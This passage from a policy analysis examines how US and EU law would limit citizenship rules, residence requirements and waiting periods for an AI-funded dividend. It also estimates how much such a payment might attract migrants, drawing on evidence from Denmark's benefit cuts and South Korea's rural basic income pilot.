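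The Court did not decide whether Alaska could have counted only years of residence after the law passed. Justice Brennan, writing for himself and three colleagues, thought that version might well fail too, because if every state rewarded seniority, people who moved would have to start again at the bottom, and fewer would move. Justice O'Connor agreed that the plan was unconstitutional but thought that rewarding past contributions could sometimes be a reasonable aim. A plan that counts only future years remains untested, though a later ruling on newcomers makes it look even weaker.

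### Newcomers from other states

In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that limited families' welfare payments in their first year in the state to what their previous state would have paid. A family of three from Louisiana could get $190 a month instead of California's $641. The Fourteenth Amendment makes Americans citizens of whichever state they live in, and the majority held that it allows no degrees of citizenship based on length of residence.

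California defended the rule by saying it saved $10.9 million a year. The Court replied that the state could save the same amount by cutting every recipient's payment by about 72 cents a month. A 1996 federal law allowed states to make rules like California's, but the Court held that Congress can't authorise a state to violate the Fourteenth Amendment.

Even after *Saenz*, the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the state's waiting period in *Heller v. State of Alaska, Department of Revenue*, the 2013 case of the soldier whom the army sent to Iraq two months after he arrived. It relied on an exception in *Saenz* for "readily portable" benefits, such as a divorce or a college education, which someone could move to a state to collect and then take home. The dividend is cash that people can spend anywhere, and it comes once a year whatever a person's income. No other state pays one, so a person who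 moves to Alaska for it gives up no dividend at home. The majority concluded that requiring six months' residence before a long absence was a reasonable way to check that someone had really settled.

Two justices dissented on this point. Because Heller already met the state's definition of a resident, they saw any further wait as discrimination between new and old residents. They noted that in 1998 the legislature had taken the absence rules out of that definition. An official had told legislators that the change would let the state tell people they might be residents but still didn't qualify. The dissenters wanted officials to look at each person's evidence instead of imposing a further wait.

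The dissent is persuasive about Heller himself, because nobody doubted that he intended to stay. The majority has a better case for a short general wait, since officials can't easily judge the intentions of thousands of people who arrived last month. But the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether a cash dividend is portable in this sense. In his *Saenz* dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist called the distinction between portable and non-portable benefits more apparent than real, because people who move away also keep the benefits of welfare they received. A state that paid its dividend monthly would have a weaker defence of a waiting period than Alaska. A newcomer who receives $86 a month will probably spend most of it on local rent and groceries, while someone who receives $1,030 in October could collect it and leave.

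### Foreigners under state law

U.S. states have little freedom to exclude lawful immigrants from benefits. Carmen Richardson moved from Mexico to Arizona in 1956 and later became disabled, but Arizona refused to help her because she had not lived in the country for 15 years. Pennsylvania gave assistance to an American but refused it to his wife, Elsie Leger, who had come from Scotland and had worked and paid taxes in the state. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both states' rules. It held that courts must be suspicious of any state law that treats people differently because they are not citizens, and that saving money is not a good enough reason, especially when immigrants pay taxes too. It also held that the states were interfering with immigration, which is a federal matter. In 1977 the Court applied the same approach to New York's financial aid for students,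 so the rule isn't limited to welfare.

The one argument left for a state that wanted a citizens-only AI dividend is that older rulings allowed states to reserve their common property for their own citizens. In *Graham*, the Court rejected this argument for welfare but did not decide whether it still worked for anything else. A state could claim that shares in AI companies are common property, like land or oil. That claim would probably fail if taxes paid for the fund, because the Court also said that a state has no special interest in tax revenue to which immigrants have contributed equally.

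Alaska's statute requires most foreigners to be "lawfully admitted for permanent residence", which in federal law means having a green card. The Alaska Department of Law concluded in 1999 that federal law did not let the state draw the line between immigrants and temporary visa holders. In *State of Alaska v Martha Andrade and Belly Barahona* (2001), the state conceded that its statute would be unconstitutional if the phrase had its federal meaning, even though Alaska had a better claim to common property than most states would. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the statute by giving the phrase the wider meaning that Alaska now applies to visa holders.

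Courts have disagreed about whether states may copy the distinctions Congress makes among foreigners. New York's highest court rejected one such rule on health coverage in 2001. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed Hawaii to give less health coverage to migrants from the Marshall Islands and the other Compact countries, because federal law already restricted their benefits. A state dividend that excluded only the people Congress excludes might therefore survive a legal challenge, depending on where the case was heard.

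### Why Congress has more freedom

In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld two conditions on foreigners' access to Medicare's insurance for doctors' bills. Citizens aged 65 and over were eligible, but foreigners of that age also needed permanent residence and five years in the country. The three men who challenged the conditions were two Cuban refugees and a permanent resident who had been in the country for less than five years.

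The justices reasoned that Congress controls immigration and may decide that a foreigner's claim to benefits grows with their ties to the country. They held that some line is necessary and that any line will be harsh on people just short of it. Anyone who objects to five years therefore has to give a principled reason why a different line would be better, and the three men couldn't. The Court even assumed that five years was longer than the programme's finances required.

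The difference from *Graham* is that Congress decides who enters the country, so distinguishing between citizens and foreigners is a normal part of its work. To a state such as Arizona, a Mexican and a Californian are both outsiders, and the state can't keep either of them out once the federal government has let them into the country. A federal AI dividend for citizens only would almost certainly survive a challenge, and so would one that made permanent residents wait five years, which would cost each of them about $5,150 with the example fund.

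### What current federal law would do to a dividend

Congress has already used this freedom in a 1996 welfare law, which bars foreigners from federal public benefits unless they are "qualified". Qualified foreigners include permanent residents, refugees, people granted asylum, people admitted on parole for at least a year and some victims of domestic violence, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Immigration Status Restrictions on Refundable Individual Tax Credits*. Foreign students and temporary workers are generally ineligible, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island explained in a case about the law.

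If Congress created a dividend without mentioning the 1996 law, a court would probably treat it as a federal public benefit, because the definition covers grants and many kinds of payments to individuals. The Filipino nurse on a temporary visa in Ohio would then get nothing, even though Sanders's bill refers to every person in the United States. The nurse's lawyer could argue that a return on shares isn't like the welfare, health and housing programmes that the law lists, but this is untested. A permanent resident would be paid immediately, because the law's five-year wait for many new permanent residents applies only to benefits that depend on low income. Congress could override this with one sentence in the dividend law.

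Congress and federal agencies made the rules stricter in 2025. That year's budget law removed refugees and people granted asylum from food aid unless they become permanent residents. The 1996 law had treated both groups better than most other foreigners, so a place on the list of qualified foreigners isn't secure. The federal health department, HHS (2025), also widened its definition of a federal public benefit in a July notice. This added 13 programmes to the 31 already restricted, according to KFF's *New Policy Bars Many Lawfully Present and Undocumented Immigrants* (2025).

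Courts have ruled against the agencies. A federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Head Start change before it took effect and struck it down permanently in September 2026 (Balingit, 2026, *Judge strikes down a Trump policy barring some immigrants from Head Start*). An Oregon judge found that the Agriculture Department's guidance barring some immigrants from food aid was also unlawful (Law360, *Judge Nixes USDA's SNAP Deadline, Immigrant Benefit Rules*). Neither ruling limits Congress much. The Rhode Island judge objected that the administration had not used the proper procedure to rewrite the rules.

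The most relevant change for a dividend is a tax rule that the Treasury proposed in August 2026. When a tax credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government sometimes refunds the difference. The rule would count that refund as a federal public benefit, so foreigners who aren't qualified would lose it. The IRS explains that they could still use the credit to reduce their tax. The Federal Register text covers four credits, including those for children and low-paid workers. Tax Policy Center's *Treasury's Proposed Refundable Tax Credit Rule Would Have Unintended Consequences* lists people who would newly lose out, including asylum applicants with work permits and some people on work visas.

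A new dividend wouldn't be one of the four credits, but if Congress paid it through the tax system, as it did with the 2020 stimulus payments, the Treasury could apply the same reasoning. Among people with the same immigration status, the poorest would then lose the most. If the dividend were a credit of $1,030, a nurse on a work visa who owes $6,000 in tax would pay $4,970 and get the full value. A care assistant awaiting an asylum decision who owes $400 would pay nothing but lose the remaining $630.

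### Citizens whom Congress could treat differently

Congress can probably exclude some citizens too. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped a federal benefit for poor elderly and disabled people during any month they spent entirely abroad. In *United States v. Vaello Madero* (2022) it allowed Congress to exclude residents of Puerto Rico, who are US citizens, from the same benefit. Paying the island's roughly 3.2 million residents from the example fund would reduce everyone else's dividend by about $10 a year. A legislator who writes "in the United States" may leave them out by accident, because the federal tax code normally uses that term for the fifty states and the District of Columbia.

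Congress has less freedom over citizens who move within the country. In 1969 the Court struck down a one-year wait for welfare that Congress had imposed in Washington, D.C. A national dividend could avoid the problem by counting time spent anywhere in the United States, so someone who moved from Ohio to Texas would lose nothing. A short waiting period for citizens returning from abroad would probably be lawful, though no ruling settles the question.

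Paying citizens by their years of residence would be much riskier. *Zobel* concerned a state, but the Court objected to rewarding past residence because of the principle of equality, which also binds Congress. A person who became a citizen last year would get far less than a native citizen of the same age, and it's hard to see what legitimate purpose would justify that. Congress also couldn't avoid these limits by sending the money to the states and letting each choose a membership rule, because the stricter limits on states would then apply.

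### A European example

Luxembourg has about 680,000 residents, and nearly half are foreigners, mostly from other EU countries. If it collected €680 million a year from AI companies, it could pay each resident €1,000. A citizens-only rule would instead give the roughly 360,000 Luxembourgers who live there about €1,890 each, but EU law would almost certainly forbid such a rule.

EU citizens can live in any member state for three months without conditions. After that, they must be working, be looking for work with a real chance of finding it, or have health insurance and enough money to live on. These conditions end after five years of lawful residence. A Portuguese builder who works in Luxembourg has a right to the same "social advantages" as local workers from the first day.

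The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "social advantages" broadly, to include benefits that people get because they live in a country. In *Reina* (1982) it applied the term to interest-free loans that a German public bank gave to German couples when they had a child. The court held that an Italian couple living in Germany had a right to the loan too, even though its aim was to raise the country's birth rate. Giving citizens shares instead of cash would not avoid the equal treatment requirement, because an EU treaty article requires governments to treat other member states' nationals equally when they take part in the capital of companies.

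### Social assistance, social security or neither

People who don't work have weaker rights, and what they can claim depends on the type of benefit. EU law defines social assistance as help for people who can't meet their basic needs. Social security covers specific risks and costs, such as sickness, old age, unemployment and raising children, and people who meet the legal conditions get it without an official judging their individual needs.

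Two German cases show when a government can refuse assistance. Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian living in Leipzig, applied for a subsistence benefit but was not looking for work. The Court held in *Dano* (2014) that Germany could refuse her because she lacked the money to meet the conditions for residence and so had no right to equal treatment. *Alimanovic* (2015) concerned a Swedish mother and daughter who had worked in Germany for less than a year before losing their jobs. Germany paid them benefits for six months and then stopped. The Court allowed this too, without requiring officials to examine the family's circumstances first.

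An unconditional dividend fits neither category well. It isn't social assistance, because rich people get it too. It isn't clearly social security, because it doesn't cover any of the listed risks. The answer would have these consequences:

| If the dividend is | Must the country pay newcomers from the EU? | Does the payment follow people abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Workers, yes. It can refuse jobseekers, and anyone without work in the first three months | Usually not |
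| Social security | Yes, if they live there lawfully or are insured there | Often yes, within the EU |
| Neither | Workers, yes. Other lawful residents, probably | Not automatically, but cutting off people who leave may need a justification |

The closest precedent is a 2022 ruling on Germany's child benefit, which Germany had refused to EU newcomers without work during their first three months. The Court held that child benefit is not social assistance, because parents get it whatever their needs, so Germany had to pay newcomers who had genuinely moved their home there. The same reasoning would probably apply to an unconditional dividend, so a government that pays everyone may have less freedom to refuse newcomers than one that pays only the poor. After the first three months, a government could still rely on *Dano* to refuse some people, because a person without work or savings may have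 no right to stay.

A dividend paid for children could well count as social security. If Luxembourg paid parents a share for each child, a court might treat it as a family benefit, and Luxembourg would then owe it for children in France whose parents commute to work in Luxembourg. In 2020 the Court ruled that Luxembourg can't deny its family allowance for stepchildren whom commuters support if it pays the allowance for all children who live in the country.

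### Commuters and people who leave

The roughly 230,000 people who commute to Luxembourg from France, Belgium and Germany might also claim the adult dividend. If all of them qualified, the €1,000 payment would fall to about €750. In *Giersch* (2013), the Court accepted that Luxembourg could aim to have more graduates among its residents, but found that it had gone too far in refusing student grants to commuters' children because they lived abroad. No court has tested the argument, but Luxembourg would have a better case for excluding commuters if the dividend were meant to offset the local costs of AI, because commuters who lose their jobs generally claim unemployment benefit where they live.

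A Luxembourger who moves to Portugal might also object to losing the payment. In *Nerkowska* (2008), the Court ruled against Poland for refusing to pay a disability pension to a woman because she lived in Germany. Soviet authorities had deported her as a child. A pension for a past injury has little to do with where the person lives now, so the case for continuing it is stronger than for a dividend that compensates residents for higher electricity prices. Stopping a dividend when someone moves away is harder to justify if the government describes it as a return on ownership.

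### Waiting periods in Europe

A Portuguese builder in Luxembourg has equal rights from the first day of work, so Luxembourg probably couldn't make the builder wait five years for the dividend, even if returning Luxembourgers had to wait too. Courts look at a rule's effect as well as its wording, and a residence condition mostly affects foreigners. Courts have been more willing to allow a wait for jobseekers and students.

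Italy's former "citizens' income", a benefit for poor households, required ten years of residence. Italy prosecuted two non-EU nationals for falsely declaring that they met this condition. In 2024 the Court held that the condition indirectly discriminated against non-EU nationals with long-term resident status, which people can get after five years. It also held that Italy couldn't punish them for false statements about an unlawful condition. Payments that rise with years of residence would face similar objections. In *Köbler* (2003), the Court objected to a bonus that Austria paid to professors after 15 years at Austrian universities, because it ignored years spent at universities in other member states and discouraged people from moving.

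Luxembourg would have more freedom with non-EU nationals who have arrived recently, but the European Convention on Human Rights still limits that freedom. In *Koua Poirrez* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France for refusing a disability benefit to an Ivorian resident because of his nationality.

### Common designs under both legal systems

These are the likely results if a government used each design for an AI dividend. "Untested" means that existing rulings don't settle the question.

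| Design | US state | US Congress | EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | No. The argument from common property is untested | Yes | No for EU workers. Doubtful for settled non-EU residents |
| Five-year wait for foreigners only | No | Yes | No for EU workers. Possible for recent non-EU arrivals |
| Five-year wait for everyone | No | Yes for foreigners. Untested for citizens returning from abroad | Probably no for EU workers |
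| One-year wait for everyone | Probably yes, but only Alaska's courts have ruled on a dividend | Yes for foreigners. Probably yes for returning citizens, but untested | Probably no for EU workers. Untested for a dividend |
| Payment rising with years of residence | No for past years. Untested for future years, but doubtful | Probably yes for foreigners. Untested for citizens, but doubtful | Probably no. Untested for a dividend |
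| Equal payment to all lawful residents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but whether commuters could claim it is untested |

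## Estimating how many people would move

The case for a strict membership rule or a long waiting period rests partly on the welfare magnet effect, the worry that a generous payment would draw people into the country. A newcomer's gain and the cost to existing recipients are easy to calculate, but the number of people who would move is much harder to estimate. In Denmark, the best-studied case, estimates from two analyses of the same policy differ by a factor of more than four.

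### What a newcomer gains

A person deciding whether to move for a dividend would compare the cost of moving with the value today of all future payments. At an interest rate r, a payment of D made one year from now is worth D/(1+r) today, and one made two years from now is worth D/(1+r)². If the payments continue every year forever, their total value today is D/r. A waiting period of w years delays every payment by that long, so the value falls to D/r × (1+r)^-w.

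The example fund pays $1,030 a year. The table also covers a payment of $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, which some people could live on. That would take a fund nearly 12 times as large. The interest rate is 5%.

| Yearly payment | No wait | One-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,030 | $20,600 | $19,600 | $16,100 |
| $12,000 | $240,000 | $228,600 | $188,000 |

These values are for someone who stays for life and trusts the fund to keep paying. Someone who stays ten years would collect payments worth about $8,000 today, or $3,500 with a five-year wait. The wait reduces the value by more than half, compared with about a fifth for someone who stays for life. Future payments are also worth less to people who are short of cash. At 20% interest, which someone borrowing to pay for the move might face, the $1,030 payment is worth $5,150 without a wait and about $2,100 with a five-year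 wait.

For many migrants from poorer countries, even the full value would be small compared with the increase in wages. Suppose a worker earns $20,000 more a year after moving to the United States. A $1,030 dividend would add about 5% to that gain, and a $12,000 dividend would add 60%. Families would receive more because each child gets a payment too. A worker with a spouse and three children would receive $5,150 a year from the example fund, about a quarter of the wage gain.

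A payment at home reduces the gain from moving. The Marshall Islands' basic income pays each resident about $800 a year, which people lose when they emigrate. If Congress paid the dividend to Marshall Islanders who settled in the United States, each would be only about $230 a year better off after losing the payment at home. That gain would be worth about $4,600, instead of $20,600 if they had no payment to lose.

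### What each arrival costs everyone else

If N people share a fixed sum and n more join them, each payment falls by the fraction n/(N + n). With 340 million recipients, another million people would cut the payment by about 0.3%, from $1,029 to $1,026. Existing recipients would together lose roughly $1 billion a year, which would go to the newcomers. About 38 million arrivals would cut the payment by 10%. The percentages are the same for the $12,000 payment, so a million more people would cost each existing recipient about $35 a year.

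This leaves out the taxes that newcomers pay and the schools and housing that they use. Either could easily matter more than the dilution.

### The American evidence

Most research on welfare magnets has compared US states. In 1999 the economist George Borjas argued that immigrants should respond to benefits more strongly than natives do. An immigrant has already left home and can choose California for its higher benefits at little extra expense, while a Texan would have to move there. Borjas found that immigrants on welfare did cluster in high-benefit states.

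Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2019), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, treat the link between generous benefits and the number of people on welfare as a correlation that other things could explain. A generous state will have more people on welfare even if nobody moves for the money, because more people qualify there. Immigrants also go where they have relatives. Neeraj Kaushal's *New Immigrants' Location Choices* (2005) used differences that arose between states after the 1996 welfare law, and found that benefits had little effect on where newly arrived, low-skilled unmarried women settled. Agersnap and colleagues note that estimates in the American literature vary greatly, with no consensus.

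Researchers know little about whether Alaska's dividend attracts people. In 2019 the economist Mouhcine Guettabi reviewed the research on the dividend and listed migration among the subjects that still needed work, according to Alaska Business' *What We Know About the Effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2019). *A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend's Role* reports no conclusive link between the size of the payment and moves between Alaska's boroughs from 2001 to 2023. That isn't surprising, since a family gets the same dividend in Anchorage as in Fairbanks. Moves into and out of the state would be more informative, but every Alaskan resident can get the dividend, so the state has no unpaid group for comparison. In most years since 2013 more people have left Alaska than moved there, so the dividend clearly isn't enough to outweigh everything else, though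 the losses might have been larger without it.

### Denmark's benefit cuts

In July 2002 Denmark cut welfare benefits by up to 50% for new immigrants from outside the European Union and four associated countries. The lower rate, called Start Aid, applied for their first seven years. A new government repealed it in January 2012, and another brought it back in 2015. Danes and EU immigrants kept their benefits throughout, so economists can compare immigrants who faced the cut with those who didn't.

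Agersnap and colleagues compared net migration (arrivals minus departures) from outside the EU with net migration from inside it, after removing each group's earlier trend. Net migration for the two groups moved in parallel for 20 years, diverged after the 2002 cut, converged after the repeal and diverged again in 2015. At full effect, the cut reduced net migration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7% of the non-EU immigrants already in Denmark. A second comparison, between Denmark and a weighted mix of the other Nordic countries, gave similar results.

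The effect came entirely from asylum seekers and family migrants, and was almost exactly zero for people who came to work or study. The cut didn't apply to workers and students, so this result supports the method but doesn't show that they would ignore a dividend that did apply to them. Agersnap and colleagues also stress that the effect is on migrants' choice of destination. Danish benefits are unlikely to make anyone leave Afghanistan, but they may lead someone who is already leaving to choose Denmark over Sweden. The effect would therefore be weaker if several rich countries paid similar AI dividends.

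Economists summarise such responses as a migration elasticity, the percentage change in migration for a one percent change in the payment. Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020) estimate it at 1.3, so a 10% cut in benefits would reduce net migration by 13%.

The economist Joop Adema thinks this estimate is much too high. In a comment also titled *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, Adema objects to the original paper's measure of migration. Net migration can be close to zero or negative, and percentage changes in it then mean little. If net migration had been 3,700 people a year lower throughout, the same absolute fall would have produced an elasticity twice as large.

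Adema also found that the original study's age limit inflated its estimate. A marriage rule introduced in 2002 kept out many spouses under 24, so the study counted only immigrants aged 30 and over, and measured migration as the yearly change in their number. Someone who came to Denmark at 22 therefore counted as a new immigrant on turning 30. Many young people had arrived in the 1990s, which raised the trend before 2002 and made the later shortfall look bigger. When Adema counted actual arrivals and departures, the average shortfall from 2002 to 2011 fell from 3,900 people a year to 1,900.

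Along with the cut, Denmark introduced other restrictions in 2002. It abolished a form of asylum that more than half of asylum seekers had received the year before, and made people who sponsored a spouse put up €7,500 as security. Emigration from Iraq and Afghanistan was falling at about the same time, and Denmark had been taking more people from those countries than its neighbours.

Adema predicts migration to Denmark from each country of origin by taking the share of emigrants who chose Denmark just before a reform and applying it to later emigration from the same country to 12 European countries. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers. In the years after the 2002 benefit cut, arrivals were 34% below the prediction and asylum applications were 62% below it. When Denmark restored benefits in 2012, however, arrivals did not rise significantly. Combining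 the three reforms, Adema gets an elasticity of 0.28 for arrivals, 0.14 for the number of non-EU immigrants living in Denmark and 0.77 for asylum applications. The first two estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. They are also probably too high, because the method attributes the effects of Denmark's other restrictions to the benefit cut.

The disagreement is largely about the repeal. Agersnap and colleagues found that net migration returned to its trend within four years, which restrictions that stayed in force can't easily explain. Adema replies that many Syrians were about to leave their country and that Denmark was already popular with them. Denmark received 6.6% of the Syrians who moved to the 12 countries in 2011, but only 2.9% in 2015, with benefits restored. Agersnap and colleagues had found that their result held without Syrians. Even so, Adema's arrivals figure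 looks like the better guide, because it compares people from the same country of origin and counts actual moves. The asylum estimate is less reassuring because it is still large, although Germany's policies in 2015 may explain part of the later drop.

Borjas's theory also predicts that cutting benefits makes a country's immigrants better educated on the whole, because people with few skills lose the most from the cut. Adema tested this with European survey data and found no systematic change in the share of arrivals with degrees. An equal dividend would be worth proportionally more to low earners, but the Danish case provides no evidence that this would change who comes.

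### South Korea's rural basic income

South Korea has the most direct evidence of people moving for a regular payment. Since early 2026 the government has given residents of selected shrinking counties 150,000 won (about $112) a month in vouchers that they can spend only locally. Shinan and Yeongyang pay 200,000 won. The government chose seven counties in October 2025, three more in December and another seven in June 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026), these are 17 of the 69 counties officially in decline, and the president has promised to add more.

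Applicants must be on the county's resident register and have lived there for at least 30 days. People who moved in after the county joined can apply after 30 days, but they get nothing until officials confirm 90 days of actual residence. They then receive three months' money at once. The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul Office Workers Also Eligible for Basic Income* explains that residents must spend at least three days a week in the county, so an office worker can stay in Seoul from Monday to Thursday and still qualify in Yeoncheon. Anyone who cheats must repay the money, can't apply again for two years and may owe a penalty of up to five times the sum.

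Foreigners generally don't qualify for the pilot, although some can if they meet extra residence and social insurance conditions. Nearly all the moves the pilot tests are therefore within South Korea.

The pilot ends in December 2027, so a person could expect at most 3.6 million won (about $2,700) over two years in most of the counties, and 4.8 million won (about $3,600) in Shinan and Yeongyang. The larger sum is less than a fifth of the $20,600 that the example fund's dividend would be worth to a permanent migrant. The prospect of these payments still attracted people before any county had paid anything.

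In Namhae, 629 people moved in during October 2025, up from 272 in September (The Asia Business Daily, *Households of Four to Receive 600,000 Won Monthly*). Okcheon had 232 arrivals in the three days after it joined the rural basic income programme, or about 77 a day, compared with 8.4 a day a year earlier (The Asia Business Daily, *Up to 14.4 Million Won for a Four-Person Household Over Two Years*). Arrivals also rose in the summer of 2026. Cheongsong, with about 23,000 people, registered 318 newcomers in a week. Herald Business' *318 residents move to Cheongsong-gun in one week* (2026) gives the breakdown by township. Boeun had 1,079 arrivals and 269 departures in seven weeks, and after births and deaths its population was up by 769, or 2.5% (소, 2026, *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파*).

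The gains have lasted so far. *전북 농어촌기본소득, '인구·상권·선순환' 세마리 토끼 잡다* (김, 2026) reports 2,175 arrivals in Sunchang and 1,399 in Jangsu by the end of June. *연천 농어촌 기본소득 인구증가 '효과'…1년사이 2245명↑* (이데일리, 2026) reports that Yeoncheon had 2,245 more registered residents at the end of October 2026 than when it joined a year earlier, a 5.5% rise.

Some people had other reasons to move besides the payment. One mother who left Incheon for Sunchang wanted a rural school for her children, and told Herald Business that the payment "also influenced" the decision. Boeun's officials credit rental smart farms and new housing for young people as well.

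### What drew people to the pilot counties

*농어촌기본소득 시범지역의 인구 추세 변화와 의의* (심 and 김, 2026), a study from the state-funded Korea Rural Economic Institute, compares the pilot counties with 33 unsuccessful applicants. From September 2025 to June 2026, the population of the first ten pilot counties rose by 4.93%, from 318,841 to 334,547, while that of the unsuccessful applicants fell by 0.33%.

People responded to the announcement. In the first seven counties, 86% of the increase came within three months of selection, and the smallest monthly increase came in February 2026, when the first payments arrived. The three counties chosen in December saw no surge in October, when the government named the first seven, but their arrivals jumped to about five times the normal level in December. This timing makes it hard to attribute the rise to a general revival of rural life.

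Several other counties made one-off payments to all their residents during the same months, which allows a useful comparison:

| What the county offered | Counties | Change in population |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payments for two years, open to newcomers | 10 | +4.93% |
| One payment, open to people who moved in after the announcement | 2 | +2.46% |
| One payment, only for people already living there | 15 | −0.54% |
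| No payment | 30 | −0.67% |

Larger sums did not attract people if newcomers couldn't claim them. Uljin offered 300,000 won and Danyang 200,000, but only to existing residents, and neither had an unusual inflow. Gochang set its qualifying date nearly six weeks after its announcement but required a month's continuous residence by then, which left newcomers 11 days to move. Its population fell by 1.04%.

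In December 2025, Goesan county announced a single payment of 500,000 won (about $370) for everyone registered there on the last day of the month, including newcomers. That month 2,878 people moved in, nearly 13 times the usual number, but by June the county had lost a third of the population it gained. Yeongdong county made the same offer four days later, and its population grew by only 0.45%, compared with Goesan's 4.88%. Identical payments can evidently produce very different responses, which is a good reason to distrust any single elasticity.

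In the ten pilot counties, by contrast, departures between December and May were 15% below their average for the same months of the previous three years. A dividend can increase a population by keeping people who would have left, and a government that counts only arrivals will miss this effect.

### Where they came from

When people move within a country, the places they leave lose residents. Goesan's population grew by 2,675 in December. More than half of that month's arrivals came from three neighbouring cities and counties, whose combined population fell by 2,240.

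The pilot counties drew people from further away. 심 and 김 estimate that 31% of the extra arrivals came from within 30 kilometres and 28% from more than 100 kilometres. If the 31% applied to the whole net gain of 15,706 people, about 4,900 of them would have come from within 30 kilometres. The share from within 30 kilometres was 70% in Shinan, which is next to the city of Mokpo, 61% in Okcheon, which is close to Daejeon, and between 6% and 30% in the other eight counties. About four-fifths of the extra arrivals came from urban districts, slightly more than usual.

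Older people responded most. Arrivals aged 65 and over rose by between 340% and 638%, depending on the group of counties, while arrivals in their thirties rose by between 189% and 372%. A national dividend might also attract older people most, because retired people don't need to find a job before they move.

심 and 김 present their figures as descriptive and say that a separate study will try to isolate the effect of the payment. The government chose the pilot counties through a competition, so the winners may have been better run. People who moved from a losing county to a pilot county also widen the gap between the two groups, which exaggerates the payment's effect on rural areas as a whole. Nobody can know yet how many newcomers will stay after the payments end.

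The latest official figures are more favourable but don't settle these questions. 파이낸셜뉴스's *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026) reports that about 493,000 people in the 17 counties had applied by the end of October and had received 516.8 billion won. The agriculture ministry says that population and card spending have grown faster there than in other shrinking areas, and that the number of people aged 19 to 34 has risen by 9%. This is compatible with the institute's finding that young people came too, but made up a smaller share of arrivals than before.

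### False addresses

Some of the new residents are registered in the counties but do not live there. By the end of August, officials in the first ten counties had ruled 10,224 cases ineligible, according to 조 (2026), in *농어촌 기본 소득 부적격 신청 1만 건 넘어*. The largest group, 4,098, had moved away before being due any money, and 1,682 had died. Another 2,448 failed the three-day rule, the closest thing to a count of false addresses. Even if all 2,448 were newcomers, they would equal only about a sixth of the ten counties' population growth.

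The counties recovered money in just 33 cases, worth 5.1 million won in total. That could mean the checks before payment work well, or that officials rarely catch people afterwards. Yoon Jun-byeong, the member of parliament who obtained the figures, wants officials to check applicants against health insurance and utility records. Departures rose in Goesan but not in the pilot counties, which is some evidence that few people there registered and then went home. But someone who keeps a false registration to keep the vouchers wouldn't be counted as a departure.

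The three-day rule also lets people count as having moved without fully relocating. A person can keep a job and a flat in Seoul, spend weekends in the county and count as a full resident. A national dividend that required 183 days a year in the country would be much harder to qualify for by living there part-time.

### Pilots with a fixed list of participants

Most basic income experiments can't show whether a payment attracts people, because outsiders have no way to join. In 2017 Finland picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid each €560 a month for two years. A person who moved to Helsinki to take part would have received nothing. In Kenya the charity GiveDirectly enrolled adults who already lived in the villages it had chosen. Such pilots can measure changes in work or health. 오 and 김 (2025), in *기본소득 해외사례와 시사점*, credit the pilots in Finland, Canada and Kenya with improving quality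 of life and stimulating local economies. Pilots can also show whether recipients use the money to leave.

The 15 Korean counties that paid only existing residents had in effect run pilots of this kind, and their populations hardly responded. When basic income pilots cause no surge of migration, the reason may be that newcomers could not be paid. A government might therefore limit migration by setting the qualifying date before it announces the dividend. Newcomers would then need some later route to payment, and the courts' limits on waiting periods would apply to that route.

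### Moves that need a visa

The Korean results are most relevant to payments by part of a country, such as an American state. If Ohio alone paid $1,030 a year and its population of 11.9 million grew by 4.9%, as the pilot counties' did, it would gain about 590,000 people. But the pilot counties are tiny, and their 15,706 extra residents were only about 0.03% of the people living elsewhere in South Korea. If the same fraction of Americans outside Ohio moved there, it would gain about 100,000. Both estimates are little more than guesses, but the second is probably closer, because a small place can grow quickly by attracting a very small part of a large country.

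A national dividend gives people no reason to move from one state to another. It can attract only people abroad, and most of them need permission to enter. The US limits the number of people it admits each year in most visa categories for workers and more distant relatives. Where applicants already outnumber the places, a dividend would lengthen the queue without adding arrivals. More people could come in categories without a limit, which include the spouses, young children and parents of US citizens. More could also claim asylum, or enter illegally in the hope of qualifying later, and some foreigners already in the country would stay instead of leaving.

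The 4 million to 9 million American citizens living abroad can move back without permission. A residence rule would give them a reason to return, but a rule that pays citizens wherever they live would not. If 1% returned, the US population would grow by 40,000 to 90,000 people.

Within the EU, most moves are closer to the Korean case than to the Danish one. A French commuter to Luxembourg can move there without a visa. If 5% of Luxembourg's 230,000 cross-border commuters did so to collect a €1,000 dividend, each payment would drop by about €17. Luxembourg's expensive housing would probably deter more of them than any waiting period.

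Adema suggests several reasons why benefits matter little for people who do need visas. Many have to show that they have a job or a place to study, and often can't claim welfare. Refugees can wait years for a decision before they receive full benefits. A spouse's benefits shrink as the partner's income rises. Some of these restrictions wouldn't apply to an AI dividend, which would go to workers as well as people without jobs and wouldn't depend on a partner's income. The Danish elasticities could therefore understate how strongly workers and spouses would respond to a dividend, though the visa system would limit how many could move.

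### A rough estimate for the United States

An elasticity can't be applied directly to a new dividend, because the payment starts at zero and any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. One way around this is to treat the dividend as a rise in the newcomer's total income. Suppose a million people a year move to the country lawfully, and each would otherwise have $25,000 a year to live on. The example fund's dividend raises that by about 4%, and a $12,000 dividend raises it by 48%. Using Adema's elasticity for arrivals and the original Danish one as a high case gives these results, ignoring visa limits:

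| Yearly payment | Elasticity | Extra arrivals a year | Cut in each payment after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,030 | 0.28 | 11,500 | $0.35 |
| $1,030 | 1.3 | 54,000 | $1.60 |
| $12,000 | 0.28 | 134,000 | $47 |
| $12,000 | 1.3 | 624,000 | $216 |

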